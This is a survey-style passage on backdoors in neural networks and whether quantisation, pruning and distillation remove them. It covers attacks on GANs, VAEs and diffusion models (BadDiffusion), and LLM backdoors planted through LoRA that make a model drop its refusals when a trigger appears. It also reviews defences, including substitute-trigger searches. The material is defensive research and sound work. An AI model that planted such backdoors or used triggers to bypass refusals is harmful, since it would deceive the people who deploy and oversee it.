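*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* also notes that most defences expect decimal weights and do not work directly on models stored as integers. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), two detectors, ABS and Meta Neural Trojan Detection, missed a compression-activated backdoor in an 8-bit model, even though its trigger was a plain white square. However, Tian and colleagues had more success with Meta Neural Trojan Detection on their quantised networks.

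*Quantization Blindspots* recommends running detectors before quantisation. This makes sense for an ordinary backdoor, which is already active in the full-precision model. A compression-activated backdoor becomes active only after quantisation, so a user concerned about both kinds has to test the model before and after.

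## Why compression is harder to use on image generators

Most of the defences described so far use a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs to decide how far to compress it. An image generator has no single correct output for a given input, so the damage from compression is harder to measure. Generators also seem to tolerate less compression than classifiers.

### A forbidden image behind one input

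Many image generators are latent-variable models. The network G takes a list of random numbers, called a latent vector and written z, and turns it into an image G(z). Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, planted backdoors in two kinds of latent-variable model. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns by competing with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. If D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is real, the discriminator tries to raise

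average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

and the generator tries to lower it. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), one network compresses images into latent vectors and another rebuilds the images from them. The second network then serves as the generator.

The trigger is a latent vector the attacker chose, and the backdoor is the image the generator makes from it. In Rawat and colleagues' main experiments, the generator draws handwritten digits, but one latent vector of 100 numbers makes it draw a devil's face. An attacker who knows the user's random seed can pick a latent vector that the user's software will sample. Even if nobody enters the trigger, a company that discovers the backdoor may have to withdraw the generator and discard other models trained on its images.

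Companies have a reason to download generators despite this risk, because training StyleGAN, which produces high-resolution faces, takes more than 41 days on one graphics processor. Rawat and colleagues needed less than a day to make an already trained StyleGAN produce a stop sign.

They measure an attack with two squared distances, where G* is the backdoored generator and G the original:

target distortion = ‖G*(z_trigger) − target image‖²

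expected distortion = average of ‖G*(z) − G(z)‖² over random z

The attacker wants both to be low. A defender who compresses G* wants to raise the target distortion while changing ordinary images as little as possible.

The probability of drawing exactly the trigger is zero, so changing the output at that point alone would not affect the images the generator ordinarily produces. This resembles Manoj and Blum's example of a backdoor on a single point of an interval. However, a neural network's output changes continuously, so latent vectors very close to the trigger must also give abnormal images. Rawat and colleagues prove that the chance of drawing one of these vectors is above zero when the trigger lies among the ordinary latent vectors, but it can be far too small to help a defender. For example, if a generator took 128 random numbers as input and misbehaved only when all of them were positive,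 a random draw would expose the backdoor about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts.

### Four attacks on a digit generator

An appendix to the paper takes up the usual argument that backdoors exploit redundancy. It describes compression as largely unstudied for generators and reports preliminary tests against four attacks:

- **TrAIL** trains the generator from scratch. It adds the target distortion, multiplied by a constant, to the generator's normal loss.
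- **ReD** retrains a finished generator to produce the target from the trigger and to match its old output everywhere else.
- **ReX** gives a finished generator extra neurons in its existing layers. It freezes the original weights and trains only the new ones.
- **BAAAN**, from *BAAAN* (2020), trains the generator against two discriminators, one for ordinary images and one for the attacker's images.

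ReX is similar to the two-network design that Gu and colleagues started from. The location claim is partly true of ReX because the attacker adds neurons to the original generator and puts the backdoor in them.

The other attacks easily fitted the backdoor into a network of normal size. The GAN had about 2.3 million parameters, and TrAIL and ReD also worked on a VAE with only 195,000, with almost no loss of image quality. But even the VAE was large compared with what the attacks hid in it. If Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for language models applied here, the VAE could store about 700,000 bits, while a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels takes about 6,300. These attacks therefore provide little evidence about whether a generator without spare capacity could hold a backdoor.

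### Pruning the digit generator

To test pruning, Rawat and colleagues adapted the defence of Liu and colleagues. They averaged the absolute output of each neuron in the GAN's first fully connected layer over 10,000 random latent vectors, then switched off the less active half of the neurons in that layer.

Activity may be a poor guide to which neurons to prune in this layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of normally distributed random numbers. If it has no bias and no normalisation follows, its average absolute output is proportional to the length of its weight vector. Hardly any neuron is then inactive on ordinary inputs, and pruning by activity deletes the neurons with the smallest weights. The trigger is also a random latent vector, so there is no reason to expect it to activate neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

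Pruning nevertheless disrupted three of the four backdoors, while ordinary digits changed little. Given the trigger, the generators attacked with TrAIL and ReD produced a distorted image that was neither the devil's face nor a digit. Only the ReX generator produced a digit again. The BAAAN generator still produced the devil's face, almost unchanged.

The ReX result fits the location claim well. The attack doubled the size of the generator's internal layers, and the defender then removed half of one of them. If the deleted half was mostly added neurons, pruning would have left the original generator nearly intact, and that generator produced a digit when given the trigger. ReX's ordinary images also changed the least as pruning increased. Most attackers would have less reason to add so many neurons, since a defender might notice the extra size or the blocks of zeros between the old and new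 weights.

Rawat and colleagues suggest that BAAAN's backdoor survived because the generator had more parameters than it needed. TrAIL's generator was also trained from scratch for the same task, but its backdoor did not survive, so excess size alone does not fully explain the result. The suggestion also reverses the redundancy argument, because if a backdoor has several routes through a network, redundancy protects it from pruning just as it protects the normal task.

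### Distilling the digit generator

In the distillation test, a student generator learned to match the backdoored generator's images on random latent vectors. The student had as many parameters as its teacher.

| Attack | Target distortion before | Target distortion after | Expected distortion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 979.8 | 12.2 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 2,304.1 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 2,314.3 | 24.1 |
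| BAAAN | 0.143 | 1,417.7 | 14.4 |

To interpret a target distortion, we need to know how far an ordinary digit is from the devil's face. Rawat and colleagues drew a million images from a GAN without a backdoor, and the closest had a squared distance of 1,820.4 from the face. This figure seems to be on the same scale as the table. With pixels between −1 and 1, the squared differences between two 784-pixel images can add up to at most 3,136 and average at most 4. With pixels between 0 and 1, the sum cannot exceed 784, so the distances must be sums over a wider range, most likely −1 to 1.

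After distillation, the ReD and ReX generators, when given the trigger, produced images farther from the devil's face than the closest clean digit image, so their backdoors had apparently gone. The TrAIL and BAAAN generators still produced images closer to the face than any of the million clean images. A random latent vector would do this less than about once in a million draws, so some of the backdoor probably remained, even though the images were no longer good copies of the face.

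TrAIL may have passed part of its backdoor to the student through ordinary samples. Among a million random images from the TrAIL generator, the closest was at a distance of only 882 from the target, which suggests that training the generator to produce the devil's face had also changed its output for other latent vectors. The student was trained to copy any such images that appeared. This explanation does not fit BAAAN, whose closest random image was no nearer to the target than a clean generator's. Rawat and colleagues say only that the two attacks hardest to remove are the ones that change how the generator is first trained.

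Ordinary images got somewhat worse, with an expected distortion of 12 to 24, which corresponds to a typical error of 6% to 9% of the pixel range. The ReD and ReX attacks themselves had changed ordinary images far less, with expected distortions of 0.110 and 0.005.

### Deciding how far to compress

Rawat and colleagues argue that generators have no equivalent of clean accuracy, because they lack a standard validation set and an agreed measure of success. A defender can partly avoid this problem by drawing unlimited latent vectors and comparing the compressed generator's output with that of the generator they received, which requires no real images. But there is no clear point at which to stop compressing. A classifier can lose precision and still give the same label, while almost any change to a generator alters its images slightly, so someone has to decide whether an error of, for example,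 6% is acceptable.

The most common quality score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these features in real and generated images:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The clean digit GAN had an FID of 7.68, while the backdoored ReD and ReX versions had FIDs of 7.04 and 6.98. Lower FID is better, so a user choosing by FID would have picked a backdoored generator.

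FID describes the average of many images, so it cannot reveal an output that almost never appears. If a generator produces the forbidden image once in a million random draws, a test with 10,000 images would include it about 1% of the time, and one such image would barely change the averages. For the same reason, an unchanged FID after compression suggests that ordinary images are still good but doesn't show whether the backdoor is still there.

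A defender who suspects a particular target can search for it by adjusting z to bring G*(z) as close to that image as possible. For TrAIL, ReD and BAAAN, this search found the devil's face with a squared distance below 0.1. For ReX it stopped at 815.5, almost the same as the 820.6 it reached on a clean GAN. The search could therefore confirm that compression had left some backdoors in place, but a failed search would not prove that compression had removed a backdoor. The defender must also guess the image, which is much harder than checking each of ten class labels.

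### GANs are difficult to compress at all

Compression can also ruin a generator before it removes a backdoor. Yu and Pool (2020), in *Self-Supervised GAN Compression*, tried to remove half the weights of StarGAN, a network that changes the hair colour, gender or age of a face in a photograph. They note that networks for other tasks can often lose 80% to 90% of their weights and still perform almost as well. The table shows some of the methods they compared.

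| Method | Discriminator used during compression | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | Not applicable | 6.1 |
| Yu and Pool's method | Original | 6.9 |
| Pruning and distillation, discriminator frozen | Original | 15.2 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | Original | 24.4 |
| Pruning and distillation | None | 45.5 |
| Pruning with an earlier distillation method | New | 103.1 |

Yu and Pool give three possible reasons. First, pruning methods usually rely on a clear measure such as classification accuracy, while people judge a generator's images partly by eye. Second, GAN training is unstable and needs a well-matched generator and discriminator, and pruning can upset that balance. Third, a generator has much less tolerance for error than a classifier because it has to produce thousands of correct pixels. A classifier reduces thousands of pixels to one label, so its internal scores can shift without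 changing the label.

Their own method trains the compressed generator to produce images that the original discriminator scores the same way as the original generator's images. A new discriminator worked badly in their tests because training tended to end in mode collapse, where the generator gives nearly the same output for different inputs.

This is a serious obstacle for a defender, since developers often discard the discriminator after training and users need only the generator. A user without a discriminator could apply only one method in the table, the one that reached 45.5. Two later compression methods, *DGL-GAN* (2021) and *Revisiting Discriminator in GAN Compression* (2021), also use the discriminator.

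The training loss could also mislead a defender. In two of Yu and Pool's experiments, the losses of the compressed generator and its discriminator converged as they had in normal training, but the images had obvious colour errors and FIDs of 39.0 and 159.8.

Yu and Pool add that older compression methods did work on a small GAN that generates MNIST digits. Rawat and colleagues tested pruning and distillation on this kind of network, so their partial success may not carry over to larger generators. They call it an open question whether matching images pixel by pixel is suitable for large models, and another of their experiments gives a reason for doubt. ReD uses this kind of matching to preserve a generator's ordinary output. On WaveGAN, which generates one-second audio clips, it left an expected distortion of 3,029, compared with 1.4 for ReX.

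They also worry about how much computation distillation takes, because it requires gradients for all of a model's weights, and StyleGAN has 26 million. A defender who starts from the received weights might not need much more computation than an attacker who retrains the generator. Training a new student from random weights would take more, and a user with enough computing power to do that might have trained the generator themselves.

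### One network used a thousand times

Diffusion models avoid some of these obstacles because they have no discriminator. During training, the computer mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε,

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network sees x_t and t, and learns to predict ε by minimising the squared error. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often 1,000 times. This is a stable objective, and a defender can continue training with it after pruning.

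Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced an attack called BadDiffusion, which teaches the network a second version of this process:

x′_t = √a_t · target + (1 − √a_t) · r + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here r is an image that contains the trigger, such as a grey box or a pair of glasses. If the starting noise contains the trigger, the steps produce the attacker's target image. When √a_t is 0.5, for example, the network's input is an equal mixture of target and trigger with noise added. By the last steps the trigger has almost disappeared, and the network is mostly finishing the target image.

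Because an image generator uses the same network at every step, errors from compression can accumulate. Suppose that pruning shifts one pixel by 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, always in the same direction. If later steps did not correct the shift, it would add up to 1, half the range of pixel values from −1 to 1. Small errors can therefore ruin an ordinary image. They can also disrupt the backdoor, which has to keep the image on the attacker's path from one step to the next. A defender who ranks neurons by activity also has to consider many steps, because a neuron may be idle at one noise level and essential at another.

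Chou and colleagues showed how much BadDiffusion depends on the sequence of sampling steps by changing those steps and leaving the weights unchanged. When they replaced the usual sampling procedure with DDIM, which takes fewer and different steps, the mean squared error between the output and the target rose from 0.009 to 0.128 for one trigger and target on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.148 of a model without a backdoor. In another test, they limited the predicted image to the normal pixel range at every step. For a model trained on 20% poisoned data, the error rose from 0.00015 to 0.050, while FID barely changed, from 12.9 to 13.0.

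In these tests, the backdoor did not reach its target, but it remained in the weights, and a slightly different attack may still work despite the disturbance. VillanDiffusion, a later attack by the same researchers, works with several sampling procedures, including DDIM.

FID again did not help find the backdoor. The clean model that Chou and colleagues downloaded scored 14.8 on CIFAR-10, and most of the versions backdoored at moderate poisoning rates scored lower. The attackers had trained these versions further on the dataset, which may explain the improvement.

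### Looking for the backdoor with neuron pruning

Chou and colleagues also tried adversarial neuron pruning, which perturbs a network's weights to expose neurons linked to a backdoor. They used it for detection. If the perturbed model produced the target image without the trigger, the defender would know something was wrong. Chou and colleagues did not test whether pruning removed the backdoor.

Perturbing weights in proportion to their size, as in classifiers, made the gradients explode, so Chou and colleagues used perturbations of a fixed absolute size. They then measured the mean squared error between the recovered image and the true target. In a model with 5% poisoned data and a learning rate of 0.0001, the error fell from 0.062 after one pass to 0.030 after three. After five passes it rose to 0.106, and the recovered image had turned black. With a learning rate of 0.0002, the error grew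 from the start, rising from 0.114 to 0.163.

The researchers could see that the third pass was best because they knew the target. A defender would have to recognise a meaningful picture among the failed ones without knowing the target.

*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) used the same method for removal. The attacked diffusion model cleans images before they reach a classifier, so the test could avoid the measurement problem by using the classifier's accuracy. The method worked poorly even though the defender had the full clean dataset. At the lowest reported learning rate, reducing the attack success rate below 20% also brought clean accuracy below 25%. At a higher learning rate, the attack almost disappeared, but clean accuracy was about 10%. The paper concludes that the normal and backdoored processes share too much of the network for pruning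 to separate them.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) tested a different attack and found adversarial neuron pruning totally ineffective. Fine-tuning on clean data also failed, as did limiting the image to the normal pixel range, which had stopped BadDiffusion.

### Removing whole channels

The best results for pruning come from Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*. They first try to reconstruct the trigger, by searching for a pattern that makes the model produce very similar images from different random noise. They then estimate how important each channel is to a given process:

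importance = Σ_k |w_k · Σ_t ∂L_t/∂w_k|

where w_k are the channel's weights and L_t is the loss at step t. The product of a weight and its gradient approximates how much the loss would change if that weight became zero. Jiang and colleagues calculate this once with ordinary noise and once with the reconstructed trigger, and delete the channels for which the second value exceeds the first by the most.

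Diff-Cleanse removed backdoors planted by three attack methods by deleting 1% to 2% of the channels in each layer and then fine-tuning the model. Jiang and colleagues compared it with Diff-Pruning, an ordinary compression method that deletes the channels least important to normal images. Diff-Pruning removed the same backdoors, but only after deleting 5% to 13% of the channels. Across the groups of models they tested, both methods lowered the attack success rate by 78 to 100 percentage points. FID (lower is better) rose by 2.8 to 4.1 with Diff-Cleanse and by 4.4 to 8.5 with Diff-Pruning.

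The Diff-Pruning result matters more for the removal claim because that method uses no information about the trigger. It indicates that compression can remove a backdoor from a diffusion model with a moderate loss of quality. However, the result depends on how much is pruned. With only 2% of the channels removed, both the backdoor and the normal images were largely intact. Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest amount of pruning that eliminated each backdoor. A defender who uses ordinary compression and does not know the trigger cannot identify that amount.

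Diff-Cleanse partly solves this problem by letting the defender test the pruned model with the reconstructed trigger. Even reconstructed triggers that rarely activated the backdoor led to pruning that removed it, perhaps because they still affected some of the same channels as the real trigger.

Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of steps used to calculate importance made little difference. They normally used only the noisiest steps, those above 950, where the trigger has the most influence. They attribute this result to the same channels remaining sensitive to the trigger throughout the process. If so, repeated use of the network doesn't necessarily spread the backdoor over different channels, and the claim in *Watch the Watcher* that the two processes are inseparable is too general. However, the two studies used different attacks, and adversarial neuron pruning had no reconstructed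 trigger to guide it.

How the channels were removed also mattered. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues set trigger-sensitive channels to zero instead of deleting them. The backdoor survived in an altered form, and the target image appeared when the input had no trigger. They report that backdoors tend to return during fine-tuning after such pruning. Zeroed weights that remain in the network can grow again, which is impossible once the channels are deleted.

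Fine-tuning used images generated by the backdoored model, so the defender needed no real data. The pruned model also learned to match the original model's noise predictions on these images. Similar matching restored a backdoor in Phan and colleagues' classifiers, but here it improved FID without raising the attack success rate. The procedure took 42 to 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train one of the models. Missing training data and long running times are therefore no longer strong objections to pruning small diffusion models.

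Jiang and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker expects the defence and trains the model to respond similarly to ordinary and triggered noise. Mild versions did not protect the backdoor, and a strong version ruined the training. They tested this adaptation with only one trigger and target. Their main experiments were limited to models that generate images from noise alone, without a text prompt.

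### Prompts and molecules

Later tests on other kinds of diffusion model are less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) applied fine-pruning to a model that generates molecules as graphs. Unlike with pictures, software can check whether each molecule is chemically valid, which gives the defender a usable measure of quality. With 10% of the neurons pruned, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. At 20%, its success rate was 67% and 97% of ordinary molecules were valid. At 30%, the attack still worked 54% of the time and validity had fallen to 86%, so pruning damaged the model before it removed the backdoor.

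In text-to-image models, the attacker can also put the trigger in the prompt. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that is triggered by the meaning of a prompt. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, more than 97% of the time after pruning at ratios of up to 0.3, and more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. A trigger based on meaning may be hard to prune because the model needs to represent the same meaning for ordinary prompts.

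Heavier pruning suppressed this backdoor but worsened image quality on FID and two other measures, one of which scores how well a picture matches its prompt. The experiment used a simple pruning method based on Liu and colleagues' work, so a more selective method might still work. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) proposes using distillation to make diffusion models unlearn text triggers, and *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) proposes detecting and removing backdoors by checking whether the noise predictions are consistent over time. Both approaches target the backdoor directly instead of relying on compression to remove it.

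## What pruning and quantisation do to backdoors in language models

Like image generators, language models have no single correct output for most inputs, so a defender can't easily tell how much damage compression has done. In recent tests on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ordinary pruning weakened most backdoors but sometimes destroyed abilities such as programming. Quantisation to 4 bits preserved those abilities but usually left most of the backdoor intact. Two newer defences did much better, but neither makes the model smaller.

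### How language models differ from classifiers

In most of these tests, the backdoored model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when they contain the trigger. To tell whether the backdoor worked, somebody has to judge whether a free-text answer amounts to compliance, whereas a classifier's output only has to be compared with the attacker's label.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a typical refusal phrase. It takes this convention from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of attacks and defences (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which one classifier must label the answer unsafe and another must confirm that it carries out the request.

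The choice of scoring method matters most for heavily compressed models. Suppose a pruned model receives 100 harmful requests with the trigger, complies with 40, refuses 30 and answers the other 30 with gibberish. Counting refusal phrases gives an attack success rate of 70%, because gibberish contains no refusal, while the two classifiers would give 40%. The higher figure can make a backdoor look more durable than it is. But if we rely on the classifiers, pruning can appear to have removed a backdoor when the model has only lost the ability to write a useful answer.

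A language model's ability is hard to measure too. Liu and colleagues could stop pruning a face classifier when its accuracy on clean faces fell, because recognising faces was all it did. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that people use language models for many purposes, and that clean data for a model's actual uses is often unavailable or confidential. Of the 14 earlier defences they compare, ten need such data. Researchers therefore use general benchmarks instead. HumanEval measures the share of programming problems that a model solves at the first attempt, and MT-Bench uses another language model to score the model's conversation out of 10.

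The search for idle neurons also changes, because the neurons in many language models are rarely silent. A dormant neuron in Liu and colleagues' ReLU networks gave exactly zero. In a typical recent language model, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and outputs

SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU outputs −0.24 when its input g is −2 and −0.03 when g is −5, whereas ReLU would output zero in both cases. Ranking neurons by activity therefore separates weakly active neurons from strongly active ones, but seldom finds any that are inactive on clean text. This also weakens the argument that retraining on clean data can't change a backdoor in dormant neurons, because even a small output affects the error.

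Finally, many backdoors enter a language model through an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 65,536 weights together, or 0.4% as many. Someone who receives the adapter as a separate file knows that a backdoor planted this way must be in that file. They could discard the adapter, but they would lose any useful behaviour it added. If the supplier has merged the adapter into the model, a defender who can obtain the original W can still subtract W from W′ and examine the difference.

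### Pruning an adapter

Iwahana and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones. The trigger was a random string of letters, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. They then compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B, including CROW, which Min, Pham and colleagues introduced in 2025. CROW retrains the model rather than compressing it. The retraining keeps the model's internal states consistent from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers disrupt this consistency.

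The table gives the attack success rate first and the MT-Bench score second.

| Trigger | No defence | Pruned adapter | 4-bit quantisation | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 5.30 | 74.7% / 5.49 | 82.8% / 5.12 | 75.8% / 5.16 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% / 5.21 | 91.9% / 5.03 | 87.9% / 4.91 | 90.9% / 5.31 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 5.04 | 70.7% / 5.31 | 68.7% / 4.84 | 76.8% / 4.89 |

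None of these defences came close to removing a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tested 99 requests in a single run, so the largest reductions, about nine percentage points, are a difference of nine answers.

The pruning result is weak evidence about the effect of compressing a whole language model. The researchers set the smallest half of the adapter's weights, by absolute value, to zero and left the base model alone, so they removed about 0.15% of all the weights. If an adapter's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smaller half contributes only about 7% of the sum of their squares, so the adapter may have lost much less than "half" suggests. The test does show that a backdoor can survive magnitude pruning even when the defender prunes only the component that contains it. The same was true of the adapters with compression-activated backdoors described earlier.

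The quantisation result is more informative because it concerns the whole model. Rounding to 4 bits changed the outcome on one, five and nine of the 99 requests and lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Quantising one of these models to save memory would therefore have left the backdoor working.

### Compressing the whole model

Li and colleagues tested five models against four attacks, which plant the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data or editing weights directly. For generic pruning they used Wanda, one of the three methods that Egashira and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the HumanEval score, both averaged over the four attacks. The last column shows Li and colleagues' own defence, which weakens selected neurons.

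| Model | No defence | Generic pruning | 4-bit quantisation | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% / 11.3% | 20.9% / 4.1% | 70.7% / 10.5% | 10.5% / 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% / 49.0% | 37.0% / 2.2% | 55.2% / 46.4% | 0.2% / 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% / 45.9% | 25.6% / 43.6% | 12.7% / 43.5% | 0.3% / 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% / 74.8% | 32.5% / 45.0% | 55.7% / 69.9% | 1.5% / 73.4% |
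| Qwen3-8B | 64.5% / 80.8% | 33.3% / 39.2% | 67.0% / 79.8% | 0.2% / 79.2% |

Generic pruning did worst on Llama-3.1-8B. It cut the average score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 48.99% to 2.23%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 37.02% of triggered requests.

A defender who judged Llama-3.1-8B only by its conversation might have missed the damage, because the same pruning lowered its MT-Bench score only from 7.89 to 7.04. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, pruning roughly halved both scores. An acceptable result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a pruned language model still works, much as average accuracy hid the classes that suffered most in Hooker and colleagues' image classifiers.

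Some of the apparent success may also come from this damage. On Gemma-2-9B, the average attack success rate fell slightly, but only because pruning reduced the rate for one of the four attacks from 21.4% to 0.6%. In that model, pruning also reduced the score for answering everyday questions from 74.8% to 1.7%, although the MT-Bench score fell much less. The average success rate for the other three attacks rose slightly, from 32.9% to 33.9%. Gemma's low programming average is also misleading, because one attack had reduced its HumanEval score to about 1% before any defence was applied.

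Li and colleagues do not say what share of the weights the generic pruning removed. Milder pruning might have done less harm, but it might also have left more of the backdoor. Their result shows only that one setting did too much harm for how much of the backdoor it removed, not that pruning cannot work.

Quantisation harmed the models much less than pruning did. It never reduced the average HumanEval score by more than five points, and it lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 26 points in four of the models. After quantisation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.37% on HumanEval and had an attack success rate of 55.21%. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose slightly. In most cases, the trigger still worked more than half of the time.

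Quantising Llama-3.1-8B produced an average reduction of 26 points for Li and colleagues but only five for Iwahana and colleagues. The teams planted their backdoors differently, and Li and colleagues' classifiers would also have detected a drop in the quality of harmful answers that a count of refusal phrases would miss. Both teams were promoting other defences, so they had little reason to look for the best compression settings.

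The studies agree that CROW, at least with the settings they used, was weak against this kind of backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average attack success rate across all five models from 65% to 45%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate after CROW was still 56.89%, with a HumanEval score of 47.77%. CROW preserved programming ability better than generic pruning but removed less of the backdoor, so the comparison doesn't show that compression is an especially bad defence.

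In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by editing the models' weights. They found that quantisation either left the backdoor intact or ruined the model.

### Choosing neurons by their response to a trigger

Li and colleagues' own defence, critical neuron isolation pruning, looks for neurons that behave differently when a trigger is present. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method first searches for a substitute:

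1. Find short strings that make the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to harmless ones. Keep those that reliably produce harmful answers.
2. Record each neuron's average activity on harmful requests that contain one of these strings.
3. Compare this with its normal activity, which is the average over harmless requests and harmful requests without the string.
4. Select the neurons whose activity changes most, and multiply their weights by 0.1.

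Let a be a neuron's normal activity and b its activity with the substitute trigger. The method selects the neuron if both are positive and

b − a > η and (b − a) / a > λ

or if a and b have opposite signs and differ by more than η. It uses only the first test for the part of each layer that computes g. For Llama-3.1-8B, η is 1.5 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that goes from 4 to 6 qualifies, because it rises by 2 and by half of its normal value. One that goes from 10 to 12 does not, because it rises by only a fifth.

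The method selected about 0.1% of the neurons. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average success rate of the attackers' original triggers from 81.08% to 0.18%. The model's HumanEval coding score fell from 48.99% to 47.58%. The decline was clearer in conversation, where its MT-Bench score fell from 7.89 to 7.24. The defence was least effective on Llama-2-7B, where two of the four attacks still worked about 16% of the time.

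The method's selection rule is evidence against the location claim, that a backdoor sits in parts of the network that clean inputs do not use, though the method's success might seem to support that claim. The rule can't select a neuron with a normal activity of exactly zero, because a must either be positive or have the opposite sign to b. Fine-pruning would delete such a neuron first.

Li and colleagues also varied how much of the selected neurons' strength they kept. The table shows the results for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B.

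| Strength kept | Attack success rate | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.5% | 48.9% | 7.89 |
| 50% | 15.3% | 48.8% | 7.50 |
| 25% | 1.8% | 48.5% | 7.45 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 47.9% | 6.99 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 3.99 |
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.31 |

Deleting the selected neurons outright destroyed the model's ability to program, so clean inputs clearly use them, and the location claim in its original form is false of them. A weaker version still holds, in which the backdoor depends on a small group of neurons more heavily than the normal task does. With these neurons reduced to a tenth of their strength, the model can still program, but the trigger can no longer stop it from refusing. They resemble the hypothetical neuron described earlier, which served two ordinary classes at low activity and the backdoor at high activity.

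The margin between removing the backdoor and ruining the model also varies. On Qwen3-8B, keeping 25% of the neurons' strength left an attack success rate of 41.7%, and the defender had to keep only 10% to lower the rate to 4.7%. On this model too, programming ability collapsed once only 1% remained.

The experiments gave this defence information that a real defender would not have. In the first step, Li and colleagues kept a substitute trigger only if its success rate exceeded 90% of the original trigger's. Without the original trigger, a defender would have to guess the cut-off. The study also lacks a control in which the researchers weaken an equal number of similarly active neurons chosen without any trigger. This would show how much of the effect depends on finding the right neurons.

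### Different triggers with a common route

The substitute triggers looked nothing like the real ones. Most were meaningless fragments of code and text, yet they worked almost as often. They may not activate the planted backdoor, because similar searches can also find strings that switch off refusals in models without one. The same question arose with image classifiers, where Wang and Zhao recommended testing a trigger on a clean network. But weakening the neurons that responded to the substitute triggers also disabled the original ones, so both probably affect some of the same parts of the model.

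A backdoor may use the parts of a model that normally determine whether it answers a request. Li and colleagues compared the internal activity that different requests produce. In the first layers, a harmful request with the trigger resembled a harmful request without it. In later layers, it looked more like a harmless request. If the backdoor works by making the model treat harmful requests as harmless, it can rely on the same neurons that handle ordinary questions, and deleting those neurons would damage ordinary answers.

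Iwahana and colleagues found something similar with pairs of backdoors in the same model. They measured the average change each trigger caused in a layer's activity, then compared the directions of the two changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

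Two triggers that both lead to harmful answers might cause similar changes only because the answers are alike. To check this, the researchers selected 16 requests on which both triggers and a string found by search produced answers with nearly the same meaning. The changes caused by the two planted triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled the changes caused by the searched string. The similarity also persisted on requests where the two triggers led to very different answers, although there were only four of these.

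Their defence uses this overlap. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this also cut the success rates of the three unknown triggers from 78–93% to 1–7%, without lowering the MT-Bench score. Refusal training without a planted trigger was less effective, leaving the rates at 58%, 88% and 24%.

The method depends on knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Removing a defender's backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected an unknown backdoor that switched off refusals. Backdoors therefore seem to share a route only when they cause the same kind of misbehaviour. A pruning rule that works on one kind may fail on another, which could help explain why *ToxScreen* found that backdoors with different effects responded differently to pruning.

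Chen and colleagues instead look for features that backdoors have in common in the weights. They train pairs of models, one clean and one backdoored, and subtract one's weights from the other's. They report that different attacks change the weights in related directions, and that the resemblance to a suspicious model's own changes often rises sharply at a certain layer. Their defence leaves the layers below that one unchanged. Above it, they break down the weight changes between the base model and the suspicious model into components, and scale down those most like the backdoors they trained. They report attack success rates below 10% and a performance loss of less than 3% on clean tasks.

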